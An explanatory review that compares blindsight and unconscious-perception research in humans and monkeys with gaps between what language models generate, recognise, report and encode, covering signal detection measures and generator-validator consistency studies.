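# Gaps between what language models recognise, generate and encode, compared with perception without reported awareness

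## What is the human finding, and what in language models resembles it?

Blindsight is the ability of some people with damage to the primary visual cortex to respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is at the back of the brain and relays most information from the eyes to other visual areas. Damage on one side leaves a person blind in the opposite half of the visual field. If a line appears in the blind half and the patient is asked about it, the patient says there was no line. Yet some patients, when pressed to guess whether it was horizontal or vertical, are right far more often than chance would predict.

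Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, show gaps that look similar. A model may pick the right answer from a list after failing to produce it unaided, or produce an answer and then reject it. Researchers can also train a classifier on a model's internal activity to recover an answer the model does not give. These gaps may have the same structure as the human finding, or they may show only that different tests give different results.

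### Blindsight

The patient known as DB lost the right half of V1 when surgeons removed a tangle of blood vessels. He became blind to everything left of centre, but Scientific American describes how he could accurately guess the shape and position of targets there. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* summarises the first experiments on him, which the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues ran in the 1970s. DB first moved his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, and these movements matched its true position only weakly. When he reached for the spot with a finger instead, he matched it very clearly, especially for larger targets. He could also tell an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance. The amount of vision that the experimenters found in this first patient therefore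 depended on the response they asked for.

Patients like DB insist that they are "just guessing". To check this, Weiskrantz introduced what he called commentary keys, which the patient presses after each forced guess to indicate whether he was aware of the stimulus. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, count the keys among his main contributions, because vision scientists of the time rarely asked about experience. Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, describes how GY, who had lost the left V1 in a road accident at the age of eight, used two keys to report which way a spot had moved and two more to report whether he had had any experience of it, however slight. As the contrast between spot and background fell, the share of trials on which he reported awareness dropped sharply, while his accuracy stayed high. At low speeds he reported no awareness and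 still discriminated well.

The report need not be verbal. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig trained monkeys that lacked V1 on one side to press a separate "no light" panel whenever no light appeared in their intact field. The monkeys could locate lights in the blind field very well, but Weiskrantz recounts that when a light appeared there during this task, they pressed the "no light" panel.

Only a minority of patients with V1 damage have shown blindsight in tests, partly because their lesions differ in extent and partly because small details of the stimulus matter. GY scored at chance when a patch of light came on gradually, but almost perfectly when it came on slightly more abruptly. Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022), in *The nature of blindsight*, distinguish type I blindsight, in which patients discriminate with no awareness, from type II, in which they also have some feeling that something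 happened. They also describe the reverse pattern, blindsense, in which patients correctly report feeling something when a stimulus appears but score at chance when they have to detect or discriminate it. Half of the patients in one cohort showed this pattern. The concept is still disputed, but if it holds up, either report or discrimination can succeed when the other fails, so neither is simply the more sensitive test.

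### Objective and subjective thresholds

An objective measure of awareness scores a person's responses against the stimulus, usually as accuracy in a forced choice among a few given options. A subjective measure relies on what people say about their own experience or confidence. A stimulus is below the objective threshold when people discriminate it no better than chance, and below the subjective threshold when they report not perceiving it.

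Type I blindsight falls between the two. In *New methods, old questions*, Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025) explain why researchers can disagree about the same data. Those who rely on the objective threshold take any above-chance discrimination as a sign of awareness, so they conclude that the patient sees something and under-reports it. Those who rely on the subjective threshold take it as evidence of perception without awareness if the patient denies seeing anything.

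Both the effect and the doubts about it date from the first experiments. In *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1884), Peirce and Jastrow reported trials on themselves. Each man felt two slightly different pressures on a fingertip, judged which was greater, and rated his confidence from 0 to 3. A zero meant that it "seemed nonsensical to answer at all". Peirce was right on 436 of his 706 zero-confidence trials, or 62 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Jastrow was right on 70 per cent of his 1,123 zero-confidence trials in a first series. They took a zero to mean that the observer had noticed no preference while attending as closely as he conveniently could, so he may have overlooked a faint one. Jastrow's use of zero also rose from 57 to 93 per cent of his trials when he moved on to smaller differences in weight, even though his judgments became more precise.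 They attributed his loss of confidence to his no longer having a large difference fresh in memory.

Similar demonstrations followed for decades. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2024) describes how Boris Sidis held up cards so far away that people reported only a blur, yet they still did better than chance at saying whether a card carried a letter or a digit. In 1960 Charles Eriksen criticised all of this work, arguing that a report of seeing nothing might reflect only how much evidence a person wants before claiming to have seen something. Researchers turned to objective tests, which had their own problems. Anthony Marcel reported that words people could not detect still affected their responses to related words, an effect called priming. But his study treated people as unaware if they scored below 60 per cent on a test where chance was 50, and a later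 attempt with stricter criteria failed to reproduce the result, as Jimenez and colleagues point out in the 2025 review. By the mid-1980s psychologists were distinguishing the subjective threshold, below which people report no awareness, from the objective threshold, below which they score at chance, because priming that occurs below the subjective threshold can disappear at the objective one.

### Sensitivity, criterion and AUROC

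Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions made under noise, makes Eriksen's objection precise. Suppose each trial produces some internal evidence that a stimulus is present, and the amount varies randomly around an average. The average is 0 on sham trials, in which the experimenter presents nothing, and 1 on real trials. On both kinds of trial, the amount follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so here d′ = 1. The criterion is the level of evidence above which the person says yes.

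A cautious person might set the criterion at 2. The evidence then passes it on 16 per cent of real trials (hits) and 2 per cent of sham trials (false alarms). A bolder person with the criterion at 0.5 would have 69 per cent hits and 31 per cent false alarms. Their answers look very different, but their sensitivity is the same. Researchers calculate it as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the cautious person this gives −1 − (−2) = 1, and for the bold one 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.

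Suppose the experimenter instead presents two intervals, one with the stimulus and one without, and asks which contained it. The criterion no longer matters, because the person only has to choose the interval with more evidence of the stimulus. With d′ = 1, they choose correctly 76 per cent of the time. This proportion equals the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance.

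The cautious person therefore denies seeing 84 per cent of the stimuli but still guesses right 76 per cent of the time, using a single source of evidence. This illustrates the one-signal model, the hypothesis that all the tests use the same internal strength value and differ only in their decision rules. This is a practical concern because experimenters typically measure discrimination by forced choice and awareness by a yes-or-no question, as *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* notes. Researchers have directly tested whether a cautious criterion can account for the patients' results.

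AUROC also works for graded answers. The team that described blindsense gave patients a five-step scale running from "I did not see anything" to "I clearly saw something and can identify it", and used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated trials with a stimulus from trials without one. Only the order of the ratings counts, so a patient who never uses the top of the scale can still score well. The same calculation can also measure type-2 sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence ratings separate their correct answers from their wrong ones.

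### Readouts of a language model

People without brain damage also show gaps between answering freely and choosing between options. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) studied garbled voice commands that speech-recognition software can transcribe but that no human listener had managed to transcribe in earlier work. Lepori and Firestone played people 54 such clips forwards and backwards and asked which version contained English, and people could tell. In further experiments, listeners supplied the last word of familiar phrases and solved simple sums posed in the same garbled speech. Choosing between two clips takes less information than transcribing one, so a failure to transcribe is weak evidence of how much a listener has understood. Lepori and Firestone left open whether the same caution applies to tests of machines.

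For a language model, all such tests start from one calculation. The model splits a question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises every list in the light of the tokens before it. The numbers produced along the way are the model's activations. At the end of the question, an output layer converts the last list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If token *i* has score zᵢ, its probability of coming next is

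pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated with the earlier ones in place.

A readout is any procedure that extracts an answer or score from a system. The example below uses an imaginary model with 32 layers and the question "What is the capital of Canada?" The correct answer is Ottawa, and all the results are invented.

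| Readout | What the researcher does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answer | Lets the model answer with no options supplied (free generation) | "Toronto" in 48 runs out of 100, "Ottawa" in 31 |
| Probability of a given answer | Looks up the probability of "Ottawa" as the answer | 0.31 |
| Forced choice | Adds "A: Ottawa, B: Toronto" to the question and compares the probabilities of A and B | A, with 0.64 |
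| Verification | Asks whether Ottawa is the capital, then separately whether Toronto is | "Yes" has probability 0.80 for Ottawa and 0.55 for Toronto |
| Stated confidence | Asks how sure the model is of its answer "Toronto" | "90 per cent" |
| Probe | Applies a small trained classifier to the activations for "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" | 0.93 for "true" |
| Logit lens | Applies the output layer to an intermediate layer | "Ottawa" leads at layer 20, "Toronto" at layer 32 |
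| Report about its own state | Asks whether "Ottawa" came up while the model was working out its answer | "No" |

The sampled answers and the probability of "Ottawa" come from the same distribution, but a researcher who always takes the most probable answer will only see "Toronto" and miss the 0.31 for "Ottawa". Forced choice and verification are different calculations from these, because the question now contains "Ottawa" and the model starts from a new text. Verification also needs a criterion for what counts as a yes. If the criterion is any score above 0.5, this model accepts both cities, although its scores rank them correctly. The stated confidence is more generated text and need not match the 0.48 that the model gave to "Toronto".

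The probe and the logit lens bypass the model's output. To build a probe, a researcher collects statements known to be true or false, records the activations each one produces, fits a classifier to separate the two groups, and tests it on statements left out of the fitting. Because the researcher supplies the labels, a high score shows that the activations contain usable information, but not whether the model uses it. The logit lens needs no labels, but it assumes that an intermediate layer already encodes words in the form that the output layer takes as input.

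Seven of these readouts concern Canada, or how likely an answer about Canada is to be right. The report about the model's own state concerns events inside the model, and is the closest in the table to GY's commentary keys. To score it, a researcher needs independent evidence of what happened in the activations. The researcher also needs sham trials, because a model that always outputs "no" will be correct whenever nothing happened.

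### Two readings of the gaps

On one reading, some of the gaps in models have the same structure as discrimination without reported awareness. The system carries information and uses it in some tasks, but the information is missing from its reports, and neither an easier test nor a cautious criterion for reporting explains the difference. This structural claim does not require that a model experience anything. GY's results set the standard for such a claim, because his reports of awareness dropped while the task stayed the same and his accuracy stayed high.

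On the other reading, the gaps show only that the readouts differ. Forced choice includes the correct answer among the options, verification adds a criterion for accepting an answer, and a probe relies on the researcher's labels. These procedures could give different results even for a system with a single source of evidence, just as yes-or-no answers and forced choices do for the cautious person with a d′ of 1. Also, a patient who says "I saw nothing" is describing their own perception, while a model that outputs "Toronto" has given a wrong answer about Canada. Evidence for the first reading would therefore have to include a failure of report as well as a failure to answer, and the failure would have to persist when the tests were equally difficult and their criteria had been taken into account.

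## How do researchers tell unconscious perception from response bias?

### The criterion objection

Eriksen objected to early work on unconscious perception that people who deny seeing something may only be cautious about saying so. This criterion objection applies to blindsight too. Phillips's *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* shows that it can explain correct guesses about a feature of the stimulus, such as a line's orientation, as well as guesses about whether the stimulus is present.

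Suppose a person has one source of evidence for a horizontal line and another for a vertical line. Each averages 1 when its line appears and 0 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 1. The person reports seeing a line only if one of the two exceeds 2, and when asked to guess, names the orientation with more evidence. This person denies seeing about 82 per cent of the lines but names the orientation correctly on about 73 per cent of those trials. We can get this result without assuming a separate unconscious process.

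The same reasoning applies to some of GY's best scores. Phillips describes an experiment in which a black circle flashed three times during one of two short intervals. When the circle appeared at some positions in his blind field, GY picked the right interval very often without reporting awareness. A strict criterion would reduce his reports of awareness without lowering this score.

The objection is sometimes right. A magnetic pulse to the back of the head briefly disrupts V1, and several teams had reported that healthy people who receive one behave like blindsight patients. In the first experiment in *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight*, ten volunteers looked for a tilted bar that appeared on two thirds of trials, followed 100 milliseconds later by the pulse. They said whether they had seen anything and then guessed the tilt. This experiment and two others produced the blindsight-like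 pattern, but when the experimenters calculated d′ for both kinds of answer, they found no real difference in sensitivity.

The reporting scale can also create the pattern. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, tested GR, a woman who had lost sight in the upper right of her visual field after a brain haemorrhage. She had to say whether each shape was a triangle, a circle or a square. When she could only answer "seen" or "not seen", she called 26 of the 33 shapes in the blind area unseen and identified 12 of those 26 correctly. Her accuracy there was not significantly related to her reports. When she repeated the task with a four-step scale (not seen, weak glimpse, almost clear image and clear image), her accuracy rose with the clarity she reported, in both the blind and intact areas. Her earlier "seen" answers closely matched her "clear image" ratings, which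 suggests that she had been saying "not seen" about anything less than clear. But the numbers are small, and guessing among three shapes would have given about 9 correct out of 26, so the first test had shown little unacknowledged vision for the new scale to explain.

### Sensitivity in yes-no and forced-choice tasks

A stronger test measures sensitivity in a yes-no task and a forced-choice task with the same stimulus. The two raw figures should not be equal, because the one-signal model itself predicts a higher one in forced choice. To choose between two intervals, a person can subtract the evidence in the second from the evidence in the first. The result averages +d′ if the stimulus came first and −d′ if it came second, so the two averages lie 2d′ apart. Since both intervals contribute noise, the standard deviation is √2. The measured sensitivity is therefore

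2d′ / √2 = √2 × d′.

Someone with a yes-no sensitivity of 1 should score about 1.41 in forced choice, so researchers divide the forced-choice score by √2 before comparing the two. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, warn that the yes-no figure can also be wrong if the evidence varies more on real trials than on sham trials. To avoid this, an experimenter can collect answers at several criterion levels, plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each, and estimate sensitivity from the whole curve.

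Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, made the comparison in the blind field of the patient GY, using both static and moving targets. GY set different criteria in the two tasks, and the difference was large enough to produce apparent blindsight in any measure that mixes criterion with sensitivity. This difference fully explained the results for moving targets, because GY was equally sensitive in both tasks once they removed its effect. For static targets, he was still more sensitive in forced choice, unlike people with normal vision, so the difference in criteria can't be the whole explanation.

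Monkeys show a similar gap. In Cowey and Stoerig's experiment, monkeys pressed a "no light" panel for lights that they could locate. However, the panel was on the screen only during the yes-no task, and monkeys with V1 damage tend to look first at whatever stands out in their intact field. Yoshida and Isa (2015) removed this difference in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, testing two macaques without a left V1 on both tasks with the same targets in one session. In the forced-choice task, a target always appeared at one of two positions and the monkey had to look at it. In the yes-no task, 70 per cent of trials had no target, and on those the monkey had to keep its eyes on the centre of the screen.

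Yoshida and Isa used the forced-choice scores to predict the hit rates in the yes-no task. If a monkey looks at the correct position on 93.8 per cent of forced-choice trials, it presumably locates the target on 87.6 per cent and guesses correctly on half of the rest, so it should detect about 87.6 per cent of the targets in the yes-no task. As a control, the researchers ran both tasks with very faint targets in the intact field.

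| Target | Monkey | Correct in forced choice | Hits expected in yes-no task | Hits observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind field | T | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| Blind field | A | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| Intact field, faint | T | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| Intact field, faint | A | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

Hit rates still depend on the criterion, so Yoshida and Isa also varied the share of trials that contained a target. The monkeys looked more readily when targets were common, which gave a full curve of hits against false alarms from several thousand trials per animal. In the blind field, both monkeys were less sensitive in the yes-no task than in forced choice, though still better than chance. With faint targets in the intact field, their sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two tasks. When half of the trials contained a target, the monkeys were biased towards looking,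 whereas a cautious criterion would have biased them towards holding still. The bias was clear in one animal and less certain in the other.

However, a monkey answers yes or no to earn juice, and its answer may not be equivalent to a report of awareness. Yoshida and Isa note that GY was biased towards "no" when asked about awareness, but not when he had to guess whether a stimulus was present whenever he was unsure. The monkeys' task is closer to this guessing version. The monkeys' results show that locating and detecting a target can differ in sensitivity after V1 damage, but they are weaker evidence about experience.

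### Is blindsight degraded conscious vision?

Phillips holds that they do not show unconscious vision in GY's case either. In his view, blindsight patients have conscious vision that is severely degraded and different in quality from ordinary sight, and they fail to acknowledge it because their criteria are conservative. He explains the result for static targets by an unstable criterion, known as criterion jitter. If the criterion moves from trial to trial with a standard deviation of *s*, it adds noise to every yes-no answer, and the measured sensitivity falls to

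d′ / √(1 + s²).

When s = 1, a true d′ of 1 is measured as 0.71. Forced choice between two intervals doesn't use this criterion, so its score isn't lowered. A person with a single source of evidence could therefore show the same gap as GY. Phillips suggests that GY's criterion is unstable because he has few traces of earlier experience with such stimuli to steady it.

Michel and Lau point out that Azzopardi and Cowey had already proposed criterion jitter without concluding that it made the finding trivial. They also ask why the jitter would affect only static targets. GY sometimes reported awareness of movement in his blind field, so experiencing a moving target may keep his criterion steady. His criterion for static targets would then be unstable because he has no experience of them. They concede that Phillips could explain the difference by saying that GY has had more practice with motion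 because his motion vision is better preserved. But there is no evidence that patients like GY use blind-field vision in everyday life, for motion or anything else.

Their other main evidence is an experiment in which Navindra Persaud and colleagues showed GY weaker stimuli in his intact field, so that he discriminated equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials in the intact field and 3 per cent in the blind field. General caution or tiredness would have affected both sides. He was also just as willing to bet on his answers in the blind field as in the intact one.

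Phillips replies that GY could be using a different criterion on each side, because his experience in the blind field may be too degraded for him to count it as visual. Michel and Lau find this unconvincing for two reasons. People with normal vision find it hard to maintain separate criteria for different locations. Within GY's blind field, changes in contrast, speed or position also alter how often he reports awareness without matching changes in his accuracy, so his criterion would have to change with each of these.

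They accept that patients may experience something. One patient reported awareness on more than half of trials while scoring at chance in four of five tasks. But a vague feeling that something happened does not include the direction a spot moved, so it cannot explain how a patient gets the direction right. Phillips's explanation requires patients to be conscious of the particular features they discriminate.

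The two sides also disagree about what a criterion is. Researchers usually assume that it affects only what people say. Michel and Lau suggest that there may also be a perceptual criterion, a level of sensory activity below which no experience occurs. They give the example of neurons that respond to elephants, which sometimes fire at random without causing faint experiences of elephants. Paying someone to say "no" would raise only the response criterion, while in a blindsight patient the signal might fall below the perceptual criterion too. Both cases could produce identical hit and false-alarm rates, so signal detection theory alone cannot distinguish them.

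In another task, GY had to give the opposite of the correct answer, such as "right" for an arrow pointing left. Derrien and colleagues report that he could give the arrow's direction without awareness but scored at chance when he had to reverse it. Someone who faintly sees an arrow should be able to do both, even if they are reluctant to say they see it, so a conservative criterion does not explain this failure. However, reversing an answer is harder and might need a stronger signal.

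Researchers still disagree about GY's experience, but this does not affect the measurements. His sensitivity to static targets depends on the task in a way that is inconsistent with a one-signal model with a stable criterion. Either some information is available for one task and not the other, or making a yes-no judgment adds noise of its own. The same two explanations are possible for any system that performs better in forced choice than in a yes-no test.

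### People with undamaged vision

The evidence for unconscious perception is weaker in people with undamaged vision. Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, argues that researchers should begin with a model in which all perception is conscious and abandon it only if the data require it. Balsdon and Clifford (2018), in *Visual processing*, tested such a model. They flashed one of the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 to five practised observers and covered it with a mask after a variable delay. In separate blocks, the observers judged whether a digit had appeared, whether it was greater or less than 5, and whether its shape was round or straight.

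Sensitivity differed significantly between the three tasks. Balsdon and Clifford could account for this with a model in which observers answered correctly when they consciously saw the digit and guessed otherwise, so they concluded that the differences did not come from perception without awareness. Many researchers would have taken the same differences as a sign of unconscious processing. But detecting a stimulus and classifying it are different tasks, so a person may be more sensitive in one even if both use the same conscious evidence.

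In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, Peters and Lau (2015) looked for discrimination without awareness using a forced choice about confidence, which largely avoids the problem of a cautious criterion. On each trial, an observer viewed two intervals. One contained a faint striped patch, tilted left or right and shown between masks, and the other contained only the masks. The observer judged the tilt in both intervals, necessarily guessing in the one without a patch, and chose the judgment they trusted more. Someone who discriminates without awareness should judge the patch's tilt correctly more than half the time but trust that judgment more only half the time, because it would feel no different from the guess made without a patch.

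None of the nine observers showed this pattern. As soon as their tilt judgments rose above chance, they also chose the interval with the patch more often than chance. When they were right about the tilt 75 per cent of the time, they chose that interval about 69 per cent of the time. Peters and Lau found the same shortfall in a simulated ideal observer, so it need not reflect a lag in awareness. It arises because comparing confidence involves the noise in both intervals, while judging the tilt involves the noise in only one.

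The main criticism is that observers could have based their confidence on something other than the patch's tilt. One interval had no patch, so they could have chosen the other because they noticed a flicker, without any awareness of the tilt. Jimenez and colleagues call this the criterion content fallacy, which means treating awareness of any aspect of a stimulus as awareness of the feature that matters to the task. The same criticism applies to the "weak glimpse" category on GR's scale. Peters and Lau had anticipated part of it. If observers had merely detected the patch, they would have chosen its interval more often as it grew clearer, even on trials when they got the tilt wrong. On those trials, the rate at which they chose it stayed close to 50 per cent. Later versions of the experiment address the problem by putting a stimulus in both intervals and the relevant feature in only one.

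Peters and Lau also accept that an observer might choose correctly on a hunch, with no visual experience. By definition, they count such a hunch as conscious because it tracks whether the judgment is right. In a control experiment, they asked observers which interval looked more visible and got similar results. Their conclusion is compatible with blindsight because Michel and Lau defend blindsight as a rare condition, not a feature of ordinary vision.

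People deny seeing something more strongly when it is unexpected and they are distracted. In inattentional blindness, people who are busy with one task fail to report something obvious in front of them, such as a person in a gorilla suit. Researchers usually conclude that these people did not see it, because they answer "no" when asked if they noticed anything unusual. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) followed this question with forced choices, in five experiments with 25,000 people in total. In the first, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared to one side. Of those shown the line, 28.6 per cent said they had noticed nothing. When these people were told there had been a line and asked to choose a side, 63.6 per cent chose correctly. In a larger experiment, even the 204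 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

To measure the criterion, Nartker and colleagues asked the same question of people who had been shown nothing unusual. In the last experiment, a coloured shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often some squares bounced off the edges. About 71 per cent of those shown the shape said that they had noticed something, compared with 7 per cent of those who were not shown it. The position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between signal and noise is

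c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ (0.55 − 1.45) = 0.45.

A positive value means a preference for answering "no". People may prefer "no" because, for example, they worry that admitting they noticed the shape would suggest they had neglected the counting.

The figures describe groups, because each person can be surprised only once. A d′ calculated from thousands of single answers might reflect many people who each saw a little, or a minority who saw the shape well and denied it. The above-chance guesses would also be expected if perception were unconscious. The remaining sensitivity in the last experiment was small, with a d′ of 0.12 for the shape's colour and 0.23 for its form, and none that Nartker and colleagues could detect for its location. The experiments do establish that answering "I noticed nothing" does not prove that a person took in nothing, and that people give this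 answer more readily than their evidence warrants.

### Comparing answers with brain activity

Many experiments compare what people say with their brain activity. In *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli* (2021), Stein, Kaiser and colleagues showed faces and houses to 43 people in a brain scanner, each image for 17 milliseconds between two masks. On every trial, people said whether the image was a face or a house and whether it had been visible. With the strongest masks, they could not tell faces from houses. Their average d′ was 0.02, and a Bayesian test favoured chance performance over better-than-chance performance by about four to one.

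Stein and colleagues then compared the activity on these trials with patterns recorded while the same people looked at unmasked faces and houses. The activity matched the pattern for the correct category better than that for the wrong one, both in V1 and in a higher area that responds to objects. Brain activity therefore contained information about the category even though people performed at chance.

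On other trials, the program used weaker masks, adjusted so that people called about half of the pictures invisible. People were supposed to say "invisible" only if they had absolutely no idea what the picture was, but their d′ on those trials was 1.20, equivalent to roughly 73 per cent correct. Pictures that people merely called invisible produced more category information in higher visual areas than in V1, as visible pictures did, whereas pictures that they could not discriminate produced about the same amount in each area. The definition of "invisible" therefore affects how much unconscious processing an experiment appears to reveal.

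To show that brain activity carries more information about a stimulus than a person's responses do, researchers need to put both sensitivities on the same scale and test the difference. The result with the strongest masks comes from two separate tests, in which behaviour does not differ significantly from chance and brain activity does. Streicher, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, explain why it is a fallacy to infer a difference in sensitivity from such a pair of tests. The non-significant result may only mean that there were too few trials to detect a weak ability, and the significant result may reflect a very small effect that the experimenters measured many times.

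Published papers usually report a *t* value for brain activity, which measures how reliably an effect differs from zero and increases with the number of people and trials. Streicher and colleagues convert it into a sensitivity:

d′ for brain activity = t × c.

Here *c* is a scaling factor, unrelated to the criterion, that depends on the number of people, the number of trials and how much people differ. For Stein and colleagues' experiment it is about 0.025, so their t of 3.28 for the object area becomes a d′ of 0.08. This is 0.06 higher than the behavioural d′ of 0.02, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.14. The brain activity contained information about the pictures, but these figures do not show that it contained more than people's answers did.

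Streicher and colleagues applied the method to 80 experimental conditions from 16 brain-imaging studies, all presented as evidence of unconscious processing. Brain activity was significantly more sensitive than behaviour in 8 conditions, which came from only three studies, and behaviour was more sensitive in 2. The largest advantage for brain activity, a d′ of 0.69 against −0.05 for behaviour, came from an experiment with five people. Streicher and colleagues favoured brain activity whenever they had a choice of method, so those choices are unlikely to explain the low count.

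Most of the original claims therefore lack the evidence they need, but this does not prove them false. Many of the behavioural measurements were so imprecise that they could have missed a real difference. The reanalysis also covered only studies with objective measures, so it does not apply to claims based on people's reports of their experience, as in blindsight.

Even when a classifier reading brain activity does significantly better than a person's own answers, the difference can have a cause other than unconscious perception. The classifier learns from labelled trials after the experiment and can find the best way to weight every part of the signal. The person has to answer during the experiment, from memory and without that training. Probes of language models have a similar advantage over the models' own answers.

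Some evidence of unconscious processing holds up when researchers directly compare a stimulus's influence on responses with people's ability to identify it. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*, briefly showed six people a small arrow, followed by a larger arrow that masked it. In some blocks, people reported the direction of the large arrow as fast as they could, and the small one primed their responses. In others, they had to identify the small arrow itself. They practised until they made no mistakes on easy trials, and each completed at least 3,360 trials of each task. In three of the six, the small arrow influenced responses to the large one more than their ability to identify it could explain, but only when the two arrows appeared very close together in time. This conclusion assumes that the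 identification task was at least as sensitive as the speeded task. Priming was similar in all six people, but their ability to identify the small arrow varied widely, so a group average would have hidden the differences between them.

### Requirements for a dissociation

A convincing claim that a person or system uses information missing from its reports has to meet four requirements.

1. Both tests use the same stimuli under the same conditions, preferably in one session. Many imaging studies measured awareness outside the scanner, or even in different people.
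2. Both measures separate sensitivity from the criterion. For a yes-no report, this requires sham trials.
3. A single statistical test compares the two sensitivities on a common scale, after correcting for any advantage that the test format gives. A null result on one measure and a significant result on the other are not enough.
4. The report concerns the feature being tested. If the choice is between horizontal and vertical, the person has to report on orientation, and not just on whether something appeared.

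GY's results for static targets come close to meeting all four conditions. Both tasks were about whether the same target was present, and Azzopardi and Cowey compared his sensitivity in each after removing the effect of the criterion. His awareness rates of 43 and 3 per cent do not meet the conditions, because discrimination was equal on the two sides but detection may not have been. Michel and Lau acknowledge this gap in the evidence, since two stimuli can be easy to tell apart but hard to detect.

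## Do models recognise answers they cannot generate, or generate answers they reject?

Models do both. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model produces correct answers and how well it judges proposed ones. Its size and direction depend on the task, the model and how researchers score each test.

### Early tests of consistency

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports this example and measures how often models contradict themselves in this way.

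For arithmetic, the model wrote one correct and one incorrect answer to each sum and then judged them. It was consistent if it accepted the answer it had given as correct and rejected the one it had given as incorrect. The incorrect answers were needed because a model that always approved its own answers would otherwise appear perfectly consistent. For trivia questions, the model wrote a correct and a misleading answer, then chose between them in random order. In another task, it rewrote a sentence to make it funnier, for example, and then had to pick the funnier of the two versions. Random answers would be consistent half the time.

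Averaged across tasks, GPT-3.5 was consistent on 79.1 per cent of items, GPT-4 on 75.8 per cent, and the open model Alpaca-30B on 59.9 per cent. Consistency varied widely between tasks. GPT-4 reached 95.3 per cent on trivia, but only 52.0 per cent when it had to write in character and the character's beliefs conflicted with the request.

The rates measure agreement, not accuracy. A model that gives a wrong answer and then accepts it counts as consistent, while one that is asked for an incorrect answer, accidentally writes a correct one and then rightly accepts it counts as inconsistent. Low consistency on a hard task may therefore reflect poor writing as much as poor judgment.

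Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B on only the pairs in which its answer and judgment agreed, without labels showing which answers were right. After training, its answers and judgments agreed more than 90 per cent of the time, and both became more accurate. Agreement was therefore a useful sign that an answer was right, as we would expect if the model makes partly different mistakes when generating answers and when judging them.

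West and colleagues argued early on, in "The Generative AI Paradox" (2023), that generation can be the stronger ability. They documented cases in which models produced good outputs but did worse at judging them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out that these tasks differed in kind from recalling facts, and they consider it an open question why the gap runs in opposite directions for the two kinds of task.

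### Scores for every candidate answer

A consistency test covers only the answers that a model generates. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) wanted generation and verification to agree on every candidate answer, including unlikely ones. They found disagreements of both kinds in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Its most probable continuation of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. It answered "Yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability as a continuation of "A poodle is a kind of".

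To measure the gap, they give each candidate answer two scores:

generation score = log [p / (1 − p)]

verification score = log [P(yes) / P(no)]

Here p is the probability of the answer's first token after the question, and P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the model replies "yes" or "no" when the question proposes that answer. Consistency is the correlation between the two scores across all candidates, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

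In Gemma-2-2B, the correlation between the model's probability of giving an answer and how firmly it accepted that answer was 0.76 for questions about categories, such as whether a bee is an insect. Some of this correlation arises because both scores tend to be higher for true pairs than for false ones. It was 0.55 among true pairs alone and 0.45 among false pairs. On a set of trivia questions with only correct answers, it was 0.19, so the probability of giving a correct answer only weakly predicted how firmly the model would accept it.

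Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models to rank answers in verification as they ranked them in generation. This raised the correlation between the two by 0.32 on average across models and tasks. For categories it reached 0.94, with little loss of accuracy. But training can make two readouts agree without making either more accurate. On trivia, the correlation for Gemma-2-2B rose to 0.57, but the share of correct answers that the model accepted fell from 64 to 40 per cent. A measure of how highly it ranked correct answers in generation, which equals 1 if they always come first, fell from 0.53 to 0.10.

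Generation and recognition also should not agree perfectly, because an answer may have a low probability either because it is wrong or because people rarely say it. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be correct, but the first is far more common. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a correction for this from how an ideally consistent speaker would behave.

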